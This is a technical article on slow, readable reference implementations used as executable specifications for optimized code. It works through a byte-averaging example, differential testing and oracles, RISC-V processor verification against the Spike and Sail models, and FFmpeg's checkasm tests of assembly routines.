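# Readable reference implementations kept as the executable specification of optimized code

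## How a slow, readable program can specify a fast one

A reference implementation, or reference, is a slow program, written to be clear, whose output defines the correct answer for faster programs. Engineers keep one when the fast version, an optimized program or circuit meant to give the same results, has become too hard to read with confidence. A program called the test harness chooses inputs, runs both versions and compares the results.

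Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and examining every disagreement. A test's oracle is whatever it uses to decide whether an output is right, and here the oracle is the reference. The reference is also an executable specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour that a computer can run to produce the expected answer. Processor designers have long worked this way and call their reference a golden model. Video decoder developers keep a plain C routine beside each hand-written assembly routine and compare the two with a tool such as checkasm.

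Specifying a fast program with a slow one has always raised the question of whether anyone still has to read the fast program once a person has read and approved the slow one. The question matters more now that coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with tools over many steps, can produce optimized code faster than people can review it.

### Why fast code gets hard to read

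Most of the difficulty comes from fitting the code to the machine. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. The manual page *PAVGB/PAVGW* describes the x86 instruction PAVGB, which averages 8, 16, 32 or 64 pairs of bytes in one step, depending on the variant. To use it, a programmer loops over groups of items instead of single items, and then needs separate code for any items left over.

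A processor reads from its small cache much faster than from main memory, so a fast matrix multiplication uses blocking: it cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache and finishes with one set of tiles before it moves on. The textbook version has three nested loops around one line of arithmetic. A blocked version has more loops, often copies the tiles into a new layout first, and uses tile sizes that suit only a particular chip. In assembly language, the programmer also chooses which of the processor's few registers holds each value, and orders the instructions so that the chip seldom waits for a result. Because the instructions are arranged to suit the chip's timing, a reader has to work out the steps of the algorithm from them.

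Compilers can turn some readable code into fast code, but not dependably. Servo's *average2_autovec* documents a function that averages two bytes and is written in an odd way so that the compiler can vectorize the code around it. The compiler can turn the plain version, average2, into the same thing, "but not in all cases".

### Averaging two bytes

That small computation is enough to show how the whole arrangement works. Video decoders average pairs of pixel values constantly, and each value sits in a byte, a number from 0 to 255. The reference and the fast version each take one line of C, where `|` is bitwise OR, `^` is bitwise XOR and `>> 1` halves a number and drops any remainder:

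```
reference:     (a + b + 1) / 2
fast version:  (a | b) - ((a ^ b) >> 1)
```

The reference computes its sum in integers wider than a byte because two bytes can add up to 510, which needs nine bits. In eight-bit arithmetic, 200 + 100 + 1 wraps around to 45, and halving that gives 22 instead of 150. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) gives the 32-bit form of the mistake, in which the plain average of 2,147,483,648 with itself comes out as zero. The PAVGB instruction keeps a nine-bit temporary sum to avoid this overflow. The fast version doesn't need the ninth bit because it never computes the sum.

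On its face the fast version has nothing to do with averages. VirtualDub's *SIMD averaging without SIMD hardware*, a note from the website of a video-editing program, derives it from the way adder circuits work. XOR marks the bit positions where exactly one of the two numbers has a 1, and AND marks those where both do. A position where both have a 1 counts double in the sum, so

a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b).

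OR marks the positions where at least one number has a 1, which makes (a OR b) equal to (a AND b) + (a XOR b). Substituting gives

a + b = 2(a OR b) − (a XOR b).

Adding 1 and halving, rounding down, gives (a OR b) plus half of 1 − (a XOR b), rounded down. If the XOR is an even number 2k, the second term is −k + ½, which rounds down to −k. If the XOR is an odd number 2k + 1, the second term is exactly −k. In both cases, the result is (a OR b) minus k, where k is half of the XOR rounded down, which is what the fast version computes.

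Exhaustive testing can replace the algebra here. There are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of bytes, and a computer can compare the two lines on all of them in well under a second. Once the lines match on every pair, nobody has to understand the OR and the XOR to rely on them for a single pair. This is close to the best case for the method, because anyone who knows school arithmetic can check the reference and the test covers every input.

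Replace OR by AND, and the subtraction by an addition, and the formula rounds down instead of up:

| a, b | a + b | Reference | Fast version | Variant that rounds down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 200, 100 | 300 | 150 | 236 − 86 = 150 | 64 + 86 = 150 |
| 255, 254 | 509 | 255 | 255 − 0 = 255 | 254 + 0 = 254 |

The variant is off by one on the 32,768 pairs with an odd sum, half of all pairs, so any harness would catch it. FFmpeg, an open-source video library, keeps both the rounding-up and rounding-down versions in one file, as rnd_avg32 and no_rnd_avg32. The video format determines which one a decoder needs. According to VirtualDub, MPEG motion prediction requires rounding up. Comparing the fast version with the reference cannot show which rounding is required. If the author of the reference had forgotten the "+ 1", the harness would have rejected the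 correct fast version on those same 32,768 pairs and accepted the wrong one.

The one-line reference has three jobs: its output determines whether a test passes, it records the behaviour the engineers intend, and it gives people something short to read in place of the fast code. It can do one job well while failing at another. A reference without the "+ 1" still gives every test a clear verdict, but it records the wrong behaviour. A tangled old program that a company is replacing may do the first two jobs, if customers depend on exactly what it does, and be useless for the third. A clear reference that no harness runs against the fast version does only the third, and the two programs can drift apart unnoticed. A reader who knows what the video format requires can find a wrong statement of intent by reading the reference, but will learn nothing about the harness from it.

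### Which inputs the harness tries

In practice the fast version does not take one pair at a time. The same formula works on four bytes packed into a 32-bit word, with one addition:

```
(a | b) - (((a ^ b) & 0xfefefefe) >> 1)
```

The constant clears the lowest bit of each byte before the shift, since otherwise that bit would move into the top bit of the neighbouring byte. Two 32-bit words have 2^64 possible combinations, too many to test exhaustively. Running through the 65,536 byte pairs again, with the same pair in all four positions, catches a missing mask but not a version that returns the four averages in the wrong order, because all four are equal.

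Tests can miss more once the code has a loop. Suppose the fast version handles 16 bytes per step and its author forgot the code for the remainder. It passes at lengths 16, 64 and 256, which a programmer is likely to try, but fails at 17, where it never writes the last byte. Testing all 65,536 pairs in one long array also misses the bug, because they make exactly 4,096 groups of 16. Even a test at length 17 can miss it if the harness reuses an output buffer that still holds the right answer from the reference's run, so careful testers fill the buffer with junk before running the fast version.

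*Testing performance optimizations*, a tutorial for Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test inputs, checks a fast merge sort against a slow, simple bubble sort. The first draft of the merge step dropped whatever remained in one list when the other ran out. Hypothesis found the bug with the input [0, 0], for which the merge sort returned [0].

Random inputs are good at finding faults of this kind. Fifteen of every sixteen lengths expose the missing remainder code, so a few random lengths should be enough. But random inputs rarely find a fault that only one value triggers. If one 32-bit number out of 4,294,967,296 causes the error, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of hitting it, and a 50% chance would take about three billion tests. For a function with one 32-bit argument, it makes sense to try every value, which takes under a minute at 10 nanoseconds per test. With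 two arguments, trying every combination would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

Whoever writes the test harness has to guess which inputs are likely to cause trouble: the largest and smallest values, lengths just above or below the size of the groups in which the fast version processes data, and values at which it switches from one method to another. Anyone can try extreme values without having seen the fast version, but the group size and the switching points are details of its code. This seems to be the plainest reason why approving the reference may not be enough. Coverage tools, which record the lines of code that ran, can partly substitute for reading the fast version. They reveal branches that no test reached, but they still count a line as covered if it ran on a million harmless values and never on the harmful one.

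In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes testing C compilers at the computer maker Digital. Random characters seldom got past the compiler's first stage, which splits text into words and symbols. He therefore generated inputs at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters through grammatically correct programs to programs modelled on real ones, and each level reached deeper into the compiler. The lower levels still found faults, including one compiler's failure to read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros. McKeeman says that writing a good generator takes deep knowledge of the system being tested.

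### Rounding order and tolerance

The harness can require exact equality when the outputs are bytes, but usually not when they are fractions. Computers round after almost every operation on fractions, so the result depends on the order of the operations.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A reference that adds up the list 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 from left to right therefore returns 0. A vectorized sum with two running totals puts the first and third numbers into one total and the second into the other, and returns 1. The results differ because the programs add the numbers in a different order. Neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense, though only the fast one returns the exact answer.

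Tests of such code therefore allow a tolerance, the largest numerical difference from the reference that they accept. A tolerance proportional to the reference's answer doesn't work here because that answer is 0, which makes the tolerance 0 too. A fixed tolerance of 1 would accept both answers, but in a program whose outputs are mostly around 0.5 it would accept almost anything. A better-founded tolerance is based on the size of the inputs. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum of n numbers at roughly (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For these three numbers the bound is about 24, so a discrepancy of 1 is well within what rounding alone can cause.

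Widening the tolerance always lets some faults through. If the harness for the byte average had allowed a difference of 1, which sounds strict on a scale of 0 to 255, the variant that rounds down would have passed on all 65,536 pairs. McKeeman also chose to ignore rounding differences, so his generated programs printed only a few significant digits of each fractional number. A compiler fault that damaged only the later digits would have gone undetected.

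*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a sound oracle as one that accepts only correct results, and a complete oracle as one that accepts every correct result. Widening the tolerance makes an oracle more complete but less sound. According to the survey, an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

### Pseudo-oracles and differential testing

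Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981 Davis and Weyuker considered how to test programs when no oracle is available. They noted that programmers usually run some test cases and consider the program correct if those run correctly. But for many programs nobody knows the correct output, which is often why someone wrote the program. Davis and Weyuker proposed using a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to meet the same requirements. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The programs can agree and both be wrong if their programmers misread a requirement in the same way.

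McKeeman named the method differential testing and used it at scale, feeding the same generated program to several existing compilers. None of them was the reference, so a disagreement was only a candidate for a bug. A person still had to shorten the test and decide which compiler, if any, was at fault, since the C standard leaves some results for each compiler to choose. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe the technique at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. When one version is a readable reference, the fast version is presumed wrong in any disagreement until somebody shows that the reference is. This saves a good deal of work on each disagreement, but an error in the reference does more damage than an error in one of McKeeman's compilers.

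### Should a specification be runnable at all?

Some computer scientists thought that using a program as the specification was a mistake. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against limiting specification languages to constructs that a computer can execute. They thought a specification should state the properties the result must have, and that making it executable forces its writer to include details of method that the customer never asked for. They also argued that a general proof about a specification is worth more than any number of test runs, and that it is easier to match a fast program to an abstract statement than to another program with different data structures.

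Their objection about open choices applies most directly to reference implementations. A runnable specification tends to produce one particular result where the requirement allows several, and implementers may feel bound by it. In their example, if the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a) are sorted by number, (1, a) must come first, but the other two can follow in either order. A bubble sort used as the reference always returns the same one of these orders, so a fast sort that returns the other fails a test that compares their outputs, even though it is correct.

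Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied by making Hayes and Jones's examples run. He wrote them in a logic language, in which a program states the conditions on an answer and the machine searches for answers that meet them. His sort specifies only that the output is an ordered rearrangement of the input. Run on the three records, it returns both correct answers. For the greatest common divisor, he kept their definition almost word for word (a common divisor such that no larger one exists) and made the search stop by adding the limit that no divisor of a number exceeds the number itself. He conceded that such a limit can be hard to find in other problems. He wanted specifications to run mainly so that users could try them out and discover early if they had asked for the wrong thing.

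Fuchs's reply is convincing on expressiveness, at least for examples of this size, but the specifications can be slow to run. A sort that tries rearrangements until one is in order faces 3,628,800 of them for ten items and about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. Fuchs shows how to prune the search, but a bubble sort needs at most 380 comparisons for twenty items, so it can be used in millions of tests. It is faster because it fixes a method, which also fixes the order of ties. Fuchs agreed with Hayes and Jones, however, that being able to run a specification helps little in verifying an implementation, and wrote that checking the two for exactly the same results is "usually not feasible". Engineers now use references for this kind of check, and the doubt about it seems to have been too general, since the byte average can be checked on every possible input.

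Later papers narrowed the disagreement. Gravell and Henderson (1996), in *Executing formal specifications need not be harmful*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and reported running the published specification of a commercial software package to validate it. The paper *agile specifications* (2009) suggested that twenty years of advances might have made even specifications that state only properties executable.

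A middle course is to write a checker, a program that tests whether a proposed answer is right but doesn't produce one. One of the disputed examples shows how. Hayes and Jones define a square root as any number within 0.01 of the true root. Fuchs objected that this gives no way to compute a root and cannot even be used to test a proposed one. That is true of the definition as written, because it refers to an exact root that a computer does not have. But a program can test a proposed root r of at least 0.01 by checking that the original number lies between (r − 0.01)² and (r + 0.01)². A checker for sorting confirms that the output is in order and contains the same records as the input. Where a requirement leaves choices open, a team can write a checker, or it can keep an ordinary reference and record which of the reference's choices are binding. The byte average needs no such record, since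 each pair has one right answer.

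## RISC-V processors checked against the Spike and Sail models

Processor designers use reference implementations much larger than one for a byte average. A processor must implement its instruction set, which lists the instructions it accepts and defines the effect of each one on memory and on the registers, a small set of storage slots inside the processor. Compiler writers can rely on the instruction set without knowing how a particular chip works inside, and chip designers can arrange the inside as they please as long as programs get the specified results.

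Manufacturers traditionally published their instruction sets as prose manuals. Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019) report in *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* that recent manuals ran to 6,300 pages for Arm's ARMv8-A and 4,700 for Intel's processors. Each manufacturer also kept a golden model, often a large and highly confidential C++ program. RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may implement, and its main references are public.

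Spike is a simulator that runs RISC-V instructions one at a time. According to Schlägl, Ruep and Große in *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*, it has been the de facto golden model since the early days of RISC-V. Sail is a language for describing instruction sets, and engineers often use its name for the RISC-V description written in it. A compiler turns that description into an emulator, which runs programs as Spike does, and into definitions for theorem provers, which check mathematical proofs.

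RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, chose the Sail description as its official executable golden model in 2020 (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, 2025). Groups proposing a new RISC-V extension must now describe it in Sail before ratification, although some extensions have received waivers. In 2019 the description was about 5,000 lines long and could boot Linux, but it lacked floating-point arithmetic. The Sail description of ARMv8-A was about 23,000 lines long. The RISC-V description now includes floating-point, vector and cryptographic instructions, so it must be much longer than it was in 2019.

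### One instruction in Sail and in a pipeline

The instruction ADDI adds a constant to a register. The lines that define the addition in RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* are:

```
let immext : xlenbits = sign_extend(imm);
X(rd) = match op {
  ADDI  => X(rs1) + immext,
  ...
```

In `addi x5, x3, 42`, the constant `imm` is 42, the source register `rs1` is x3 and the destination `rd` is x5. The emulator widens the 12-bit constant to the width of a register, keeping its sign, adds it to the value in x3 and stores the sum in x5. The dots replace five lines, one for each related instruction, such as bitwise AND. An engineer who has never seen Sail can check these lines against the manual in a few minutes.

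A fast processor cannot work this way, because it starts each instruction before the previous one has finished. Ibex, a small open-source processor design (a "core"), has a three-stage pipeline that fetches an instruction, executes it and writes the result back. Suppose `addi x6, x5, 1` follows the instruction above. When the second addition reaches the execute stage, the first is still writing back, and x5 holds its old value. The circuit has to detect that the two instructions share a register and pass the new sum directly to the second, which is called forwarding. It also has to delay an instruction when the one ahead of it is waiting for memory. If an earlier instruction fails, or the core has wrongly predicted which way a branch would go, the circuit must cancel the first addition before it changes x5.

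None of this appears in the Sail lines, because the emulator finishes each instruction before starting the next. Someone who reads them can judge whether the addition is right, but won't learn that the core has a forwarding circuit or when that circuit might fail.

### Four ways to compare a core with a reference

Long before a core is manufactured, engineers test it by simulating its design on ordinary computers. In *RISC-V Testing*, Taylor divides the methods of checking such a simulation against a reference into four types.

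| Method | What the harness compares | What it can miss | How closely it locates a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A block of memory that the test program fills with its results | Wrong results that the program overwrites or never stores there | Names the failing test |
| Trace | Logs of the instructions, usually after both runs have ended | State that the logs omit; tests with interrupts | First differing log entry |
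| Synchronous lockstep | Registers and other visible state after each instruction, during the run | Tests with interrupts | First instruction with a visible difference; the run stops there |
| Asynchronous continuous | Same state as lockstep, with the reference following the core into each interrupt | Values that the reference copies from the core | First instruction with a visible difference; the run stops there |

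An interrupt is an outside signal, such as one from a timer, that makes the processor leave its program and run a handler. If the core takes an interrupt after instruction 5,735, a simulator running on its own would take it at a different point because it has no model of the core's timing. Every later comparison would then fail even though neither program is wrong. In asynchronous comparison, the harness avoids this by signaling to the reference when the core took the interrupt. Taylor reports one such run, in which the tool made 515,784 comparisons over 114,943 instructions and 214 interrupt events and found no mismatch.

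The tool comes from Synopsys, Taylor's employer. His claim that it is the only known solution of its kind seems too strong, because Dromajo, an open-source emulator described below, already had a function in 2021 that makes the reference follow the core into an interrupt.

A simulator that counts instructions cannot determine how many clock cycles the core has used, so when a program reads the cycle counter, the reference copies the core's value. Comparing the two therefore can't catch errors in the counter, and Taylor notes that engineers must verify such registers in another way. Interrupts probably have the same weakness, since if the core takes an interrupt it should have ignored, the reference could do the same.

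The harness can also be at fault. RISCV-DV, a widely used generator of random test programs that Google originally developed, includes a trace comparison. Taylor found tests in which the comparison checked fewer than half of the instructions that ran. It can still report a pass on such tests, and RISCV-DV's coverage report can count instructions that were never compared. Reading all of Spike or Sail wouldn't reveal these problems.

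Lockstep co-simulation, which runs the core and the reference together and compares them after each instruction, is also slow. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *ISAAC* that a simulator like Spike can run up to a million times faster than a software simulation of the hardware, but has to wait for it at every step. Their system, which uses language models to write tests, lets the simulator run ahead and compares only at intervals. It saves snapshots from which several copies of the core, loaded onto reconfigurable chips, can run different segments of the program at the same time.

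Knowing where two traces diverge helps little if thousands of instructions come before that point. *Randomized Testing of RISC-V CPUs using Direct Instruction Injection* (Joannou, Rugg and colleagues, 2023) describes TestRIG, a framework that feeds the same random instructions to the Sail emulator and to a core, and compares the traces. When they differ, it removes instructions and tries again, keeping any shorter sequence that still fails. In the paper's example, an artificial fault forces the lowest bit of every ADD result to zero. TestRIG reduces the first failing sequence from five instructions to two: one that puts an odd number in a register and the faulty ADD. While developing a security extension, the team collected 3,509 shortened sequences with a median length of 3 instructions. By comparison, the median length was 561 instructions for programs in the standard unit-test suite and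 15,339 for RISCV-DV's.

One of the faults was in the data cache of a core called Flute. The core came with a simple 4-kilobyte cache, but the team wanted an 8-kilobyte cache in which a piece of data could sit in either of two places. When they switched to the larger cache, the operating system would not boot, and the unit tests had not found the cause. In less than ten seconds, TestRIG found a sequence with a load, a store and another load at overlapping addresses, after which the core and the reference gave different results. The designers had left out the line of code that records which of the two places held the data.

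The Sail description has no data cache, so it can't go wrong in this way, and someone comparing a core with it can see that something is broken without understanding the cache. But Joannou and colleagues found the fault with a generator aimed at caches, which kept loads and stores within a small range of addresses.

### Dromajo and the Logic Fuzzer

In *Effective Processor Verification with Logic Fuzzer Enhanced Co-simulation* (MICRO 2021), Kabylkas, Thorn and colleagues measured how many bugs lockstep comparison finds and how many it misses. They presented Dromajo, a RISC-V emulator made for co-simulation, and tested it on three open-source cores. CVA6 and BlackParrot execute instructions in program order, while BOOM reorders them to save time. Some version of each core had already been manufactured, and their developers reported that all three could run Linux.

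With about 350 test programs per core, Dromajo exposed nine bugs: four in CVA6, four in BlackParrot and one in BOOM. Several were clear violations of the standard in a single instruction. CVA6 divided −1 by 1 and got 0. BlackParrot treated the operands of a signed 32-bit division as unsigned, and it accepted a bit pattern that encodes no valid instruction. One bug came from BlackParrot's pipeline. After an exception, it let slow instructions that it should have cancelled write their results, and a later load returned the wrong value.

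A mismatch can appear some way after the fault that caused it. When an instruction fails, the core records the address responsible in a special register, and BOOM had a bug that made this address off by 2. Dromajo detected the error only when the trap handler read the register, because the harness passes Dromajo the program counter, the instruction and any data being stored, but not the special registers.

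More than half of the bugs involved features that operating systems use, but Kabylkas and colleagues note that a well-behaved Linux would not have triggered most of them. Booting Linux is therefore weak evidence that a core is correct.

They then added the Logic Fuzzer, which leaves the test programs unchanged and inserts small pieces of logic into the core that may change its timing but should never change its results. One kind makes a queue signal that it is full when it has room. Another overwrites the core's branch prediction tables, which doesn't change the results of a correct design because the core must cancel any work done after a wrong prediction. The fuzzer can also put arbitrary instructions on the mispredicted path, which ordinary tests exercise poorly. Over 200 ordinary tests on CVA6 sent fewer than 60% of the instruction types down that path.

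The same test programs then exposed four more bugs, for a total of thirteen:

- In CVA6, a false "full" signal from a queue of memory requests locked the circuit that shares out access to memory, and the core hung.
- Also in CVA6, an altered entry in the address-translation table pointed to memory that doesn't exist. The core reported the wrong kind of fault, because its front end treats two kinds as one.
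- BlackParrot lost commands when the queue between the two halves of its pipeline was not ready, and then ran instructions from the wrong addresses.
- BlackParrot also froze when a branch prediction pointed to an address at which no device answered.

The bugs that needed the fuzzer depended on conditions inside the core, such as a busy queue or an odd prediction, which the test programs did not happen to produce. For three of the four, the tests had already switched the relevant signals on and off, so the usual coverage figures did not reveal the gap. The reference contains no queues or branch predictors, so it does not help identify these conditions. Kabylkas and colleagues have engineers list the points where a stall is safe to insert, and suggest consulting the core's designer about them. On BOOM they automated the insertion, so that each point took one line of annotation, but somebody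 still had to choose the points. That choice required knowledge of the core's internals, which comparing results with Dromajo did not.

A disturbed core can also reach a state that no real program could produce, and two of the fuzzer's alarms, one in CVA6 and one in BOOM, were false. The designers confirmed all thirteen bugs counted.

In *GoldenFuzz*, Wu, Rostami and colleagues (2025) compared the BOOM, CVA6 and RocketChip cores with a golden model and reported five new vulnerabilities, four of which they rated as highly severe. They used a language model to write the instruction sequences and trained it on the fast reference model before running anything on the slow hardware simulation. Sun and colleagues also found unknown bugs in a core that had been through several successful manufacturing runs.

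### When two golden models disagree

All of these tests assume that the reference is right. In June 2026 Schlägl and colleagues checked that assumption for RISC-V's vector instructions by running Sail against Spike. Vector instructions are a hard case because their validity depends on settings that the program changes as it runs, such as the width of each element and the number of registers grouped together. When the current settings make an instruction illegal, the processor should trap, meaning that it stops the instruction and jumps to a handler.

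The team generated two sets of tests. The first contained only valid sequences, with 85,338 test cases and about 625,000 vector instructions. The second also included invalid sequences, with 76,955 test cases and about 619,000 instructions. Spike and Sail ended in different states on 194 test cases (0.23%) in the first set and 2,868 (3.73%) in the second. Each test case contains seven or eight vector instructions on average.

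| What happened | Mixed tests | Valid tests | Who was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike trapped; Sail executed the instruction | 1,803 | 0 | Probably Sail; unconfirmed |
| Spike trapped; the Sail emulator aborted | 1,038 | 0 | Sail |
| Both executed the instruction; results differed | 16 | 191 | Sail for one operation; neither for floating-point sums |
| Spike executed the instruction; the Sail emulator aborted | 11 | 3 | Sail, confirmed |

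The 207 cases with different results came from two operations, each with two variants. The first is unsigned saturating subtraction, where 3 − 5 gives 0 and the processor must set a flag to record that it cut the result off. Sail did not set the flag, and the team confirmed this as a bug. The second operation sums a list of floating-point numbers, which the two models added in different orders and so rounded differently. Both answers are acceptable because the standard leaves the order open for this "unordered" sum. A harness that required exact equality would fail a correct core here, so it would need a tolerance or an exception for this instruction. Schlägl and colleagues do not say how the 207 cases divide between the two operations, so the share of real errors among the valid tests is unclear.

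All 14 cases in the last row involved the instruction vrgatherei16, which rearranges the elements of a vector. Sail rejected register groups that Spike accepted. The team checked the written standard, found that Spike was correct and recorded a bug in Sail.

The 1,803 missing traps are the largest group, but the evidence that they are errors is weaker. Schlägl and colleagues suppose that Sail does not yet cover all the forbidden combinations, because Spike's vector code is older and more mature. This is plausible, and the 1,038 aborts support it, because in those cases Sail detected something invalid but too late to trap properly. An abort is wrong whichever model has the rule right, since a processor cannot exit as a program does. A missing trap is not always an error, however, because the standard lets a core accept some bit patterns that match no defined instruction, as Ploix and colleagues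 point out. Someone would have to check each kind of missing trap against the standard, and the number of distinct faults may be small, given that one instruction accounted for 14 cases and four for 207.

When two golden models disagree, someone has to read the standard, because one model may be wrong or the standard may allow both answers. Neither Spike's long use nor Sail's official status settles the question. Until an error in a reference model is fixed, it can mislead designers. A vector unit that omitted the same trap as Sail would pass a comparison with Sail, while a unit that correctly included the trap would fail.

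Even when Spike and Sail agree, both can be wrong, as Davis and Weyuker warned about pseudo-oracles. The two models are also not fully independent, because engineers have used each to test the other.

### Sail as the target of a proof

Ploix and colleagues attempted a formal proof, which covers all possible inputs rather than the sample that random tests check, for CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's extension of the Ibex core. CHERIoT-Ibex implements a form of CHERI, a security design in which each pointer (the memory address a program uses to find its data) carries limits on the region it may reach. The hardware blocks any access outside that region, and a program can narrow a pointer's limits but never widen them.

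The team wrote a compiler that turns Sail into SystemVerilog, the core's hardware language, so that a commercial verification tool could examine both together. When an instruction leaves the execute stage, the tool evaluates the Sail description on the core's current state. The expected results then travel alongside the instruction, and the tool checks each part of the state against them as the core updates it. Further proofs show that the state doesn't change between instructions. Together, the checks and proofs show that the core, started in the same state as the description, makes the same sequence of memory reads and writes indefinitely.

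The work revealed around 30 bugs, four of which broke the rule against widening limits. In one, the core raised an exception for an illegal load but still sent the request to memory. A late enough reply could arrive in the same cycle as another instruction's result. The core then combined the two addresses with a bitwise OR, which moved the pointer's limits without the usual check. To trigger this bug, a random test would need to combine an illegal load, a slow memory and a particular neighbouring instruction.

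A proof removes the need to guess which inputs matter, but this one required close knowledge of the circuit. The team had to find many invariants, facts that always hold inside the core, mostly by hand from failed proof attempts. Others can rely on the result without reading the invariants, because the tool has proved them. They do have to accept a shorter list of assumptions, including that memory responds within 10 clock cycles and that the code translating the core's signals into Sail's terms is correct.

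They also have to accept a changed reference. After a breakpoint instruction, the written standard allows a certain register to hold either 0 or the instruction's address, but the Sail description allowed only the address. Hayes and Jones foresaw this problem of a runnable specification ruling out a permitted choice. Ploix and colleagues made the choice configurable, along with other changes, and say that they proved conformance with their own modified version. An engineer who had approved only the original Sail text would still need to review those changes.

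The result covers a small core with a three-stage pipeline. In 2023, Joannou and colleagues wrote that verifying a complete core that reorders its instructions, as BOOM does, was an open problem.

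## Video decoders that keep a C version of each assembly routine

FFmpeg and dav1d, an AV1 video decoder that browsers and Android use, contain many small routines that programmers have written once in C and again in assembly for each family of processors. The C version is the reference in tests, and it also runs on any machine for which nobody has written assembly. Video software therefore ships its reference to users, whereas Spike and Sail are not built into the chips they help to test.

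### One routine in several versions

A 1,920 by 1,080 video at 60 frames a second has about 124 million pixels per second, and a decoder runs several routines over most of them. Compilers can vectorize some of this work. Haas (2025), in *swscale/ops_backend*, found that compiler-vectorized C "easily beats the old C code and sometimes even the old SIMD" (SIMD is the general name for vector instructions). But he judged that further gains from C would depend too much on the exact compiler version and settings, so FFmpeg still needed handwritten versions.

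When FFmpeg starts, it detects which instructions the processor supports. For each routine, it first selects the C version, then replaces it with the best assembly version the machine can run. A laptop with an Intel chip and a phone with an Arm chip therefore run different code for the same routine.

Developers test and time these versions with checkasm. Its introductory page, FFmpeg's *checkasm*, gives sample timings for routines that decode symbols from a compressed stream. SSE2 instructions work on 16 bytes at a time and AVX2 instructions on up to 32.

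| Routine | C version (cycles) | Assembly version (cycles) | Speed relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| msac_decode_symbol_adapt16 | 44.1 | AVX2: 12.8 | 3.45 |
| msac_decode_symbol_adapt16 | 44.1 | SSE2: 14.6 | 3.03 |
| msac_decode_symbol_adapt4 | 19.3 | SSE2: 12.8 | 1.51 |
| msac_decode_bool_adapt | 7.1 | SSE2: 7.4 | 0.97 |

The assembly in the last row is 0.3 cycles slower than the C, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either measurement (0.6). The routine takes so few cycles that vector instructions have little to speed up.

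### A checkasm test, step by step

VideoLAN's *checkasm*, from the non-profit organisation behind dav1d, has a short example that tests a routine for adding two arrays of bytes. The test does the following:

1. It sets aside two input arrays of 1,024 bytes, and an output array for each version of the routine. The outputs are 16-bit numbers, so the sums cannot overflow.
2. It fills the inputs with a mixture of pseudo-random bytes and deliberately awkward values.
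3. For each width from 1 to 1,024, doubling each time, it fills both output arrays with a constant value.
4. It calls the C version and then the new version on the same inputs.
5. It compares the two output arrays and reports any difference.
6. It times the new version at the full width.

checkasm repeats this for each set of vector instructions that the processor supports, so one recent x86 machine can test the SSE2 and the AVX2 versions. It also prints the seed that started its random number generator. When a test fails, a developer can run checkasm again with that seed to get the same inputs.

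The example only tries widths that are powers of two. If the fast version adds 16 bytes per step, these widths never test a full step followed by a remainder, as a width of 17 would. This may not matter much for a decoder, since video formats mostly divide pictures into blocks with sides such as 4, 8 or 16. It matters more for code that has to handle pictures of any width.

FFmpeg's guide *Writing Tests* includes an example that uses both random input and a hand-made worst case, a descending sequence of values. It also shows how to limit random values to 10 or 12 bits for video that uses that range. Its floating-point example allows results to differ by one unit in the last place, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

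### Registers, the stack and writes past the buffer

An assembly routine can return the right numbers and still break the program that called it. A calling convention specifies which registers a function must leave unchanged when it returns. C compilers follow it automatically, but assembly programmers have to do so themselves. If a routine overwrites a register in which its caller keeps a loop counter, the program goes wrong later, in code that is itself correct.

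A May 2026 entry in FFmpeg's *Commit graph*, the scaler's log of changes, describes new routines written with NEON, Arm's vector instructions, that use registers v8 and v9. Arm's convention requires a function to restore the lower halves of these registers, so the routines save them at the start and reload them at the end. If the programmer had forgotten to do this, every pixel would still have matched the C version, but checkasm would have reported the omission because it checks the registers after calling the new version.

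FFmpeg lists several such failures in a sample run. One routine fails to preserve six registers, another corrupts the stack, where functions keep their temporary data, and a third contains an instruction that the processor cannot execute. A fourth writes only 60 of the 64 bytes it should. checkasm prints both outputs, and the last four bytes of the faulty output still hold the constant from before the call.

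checkasm can detect the opposite fault too, a routine that writes too much. The output buffers have padding around the picture, and a test can compare the padding along with the pixels. Some vector routines write past the right edge on purpose, because writing whole groups of pixels is faster and their callers leave room for it. For these, FFmpeg offers a variant of the check that permits writing up to the next multiple of 16 pixels, for example.

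Besides the output, checkasm verifies registers, the stack and the vector state on x86 and RISC-V, but only registers on LoongArch, a Chinese processor family. On PowerPC it verifies only the output.

checkasm goes back to x264, an encoder for H.264 video. FFmpeg and dav1d each had their own copy, and developers carried improvements from one to another by hand. Storsjö (2020), in *checkasm*, for instance, brought dav1d's function for comparing blocks of memory into FFmpeg. The present checkasm is a separate library that any project can load. Its developers started from dav1d's copy because it had the most complete set of features, a permissive licence and a modern build system.

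### A C reference for FFmpeg's scaler

FFmpeg's scaler changes the size and pixel format of pictures. In 2025 Haas added a new design that builds each conversion from small operations, such as reading pixels, multiplying them by a constant and limiting them to a maximum. He wrote a C version of the operations to "serve as a reference for the SIMD backends to come", and placed it before the x86 version in his series of patches. FFmpeg committed the C version that September.

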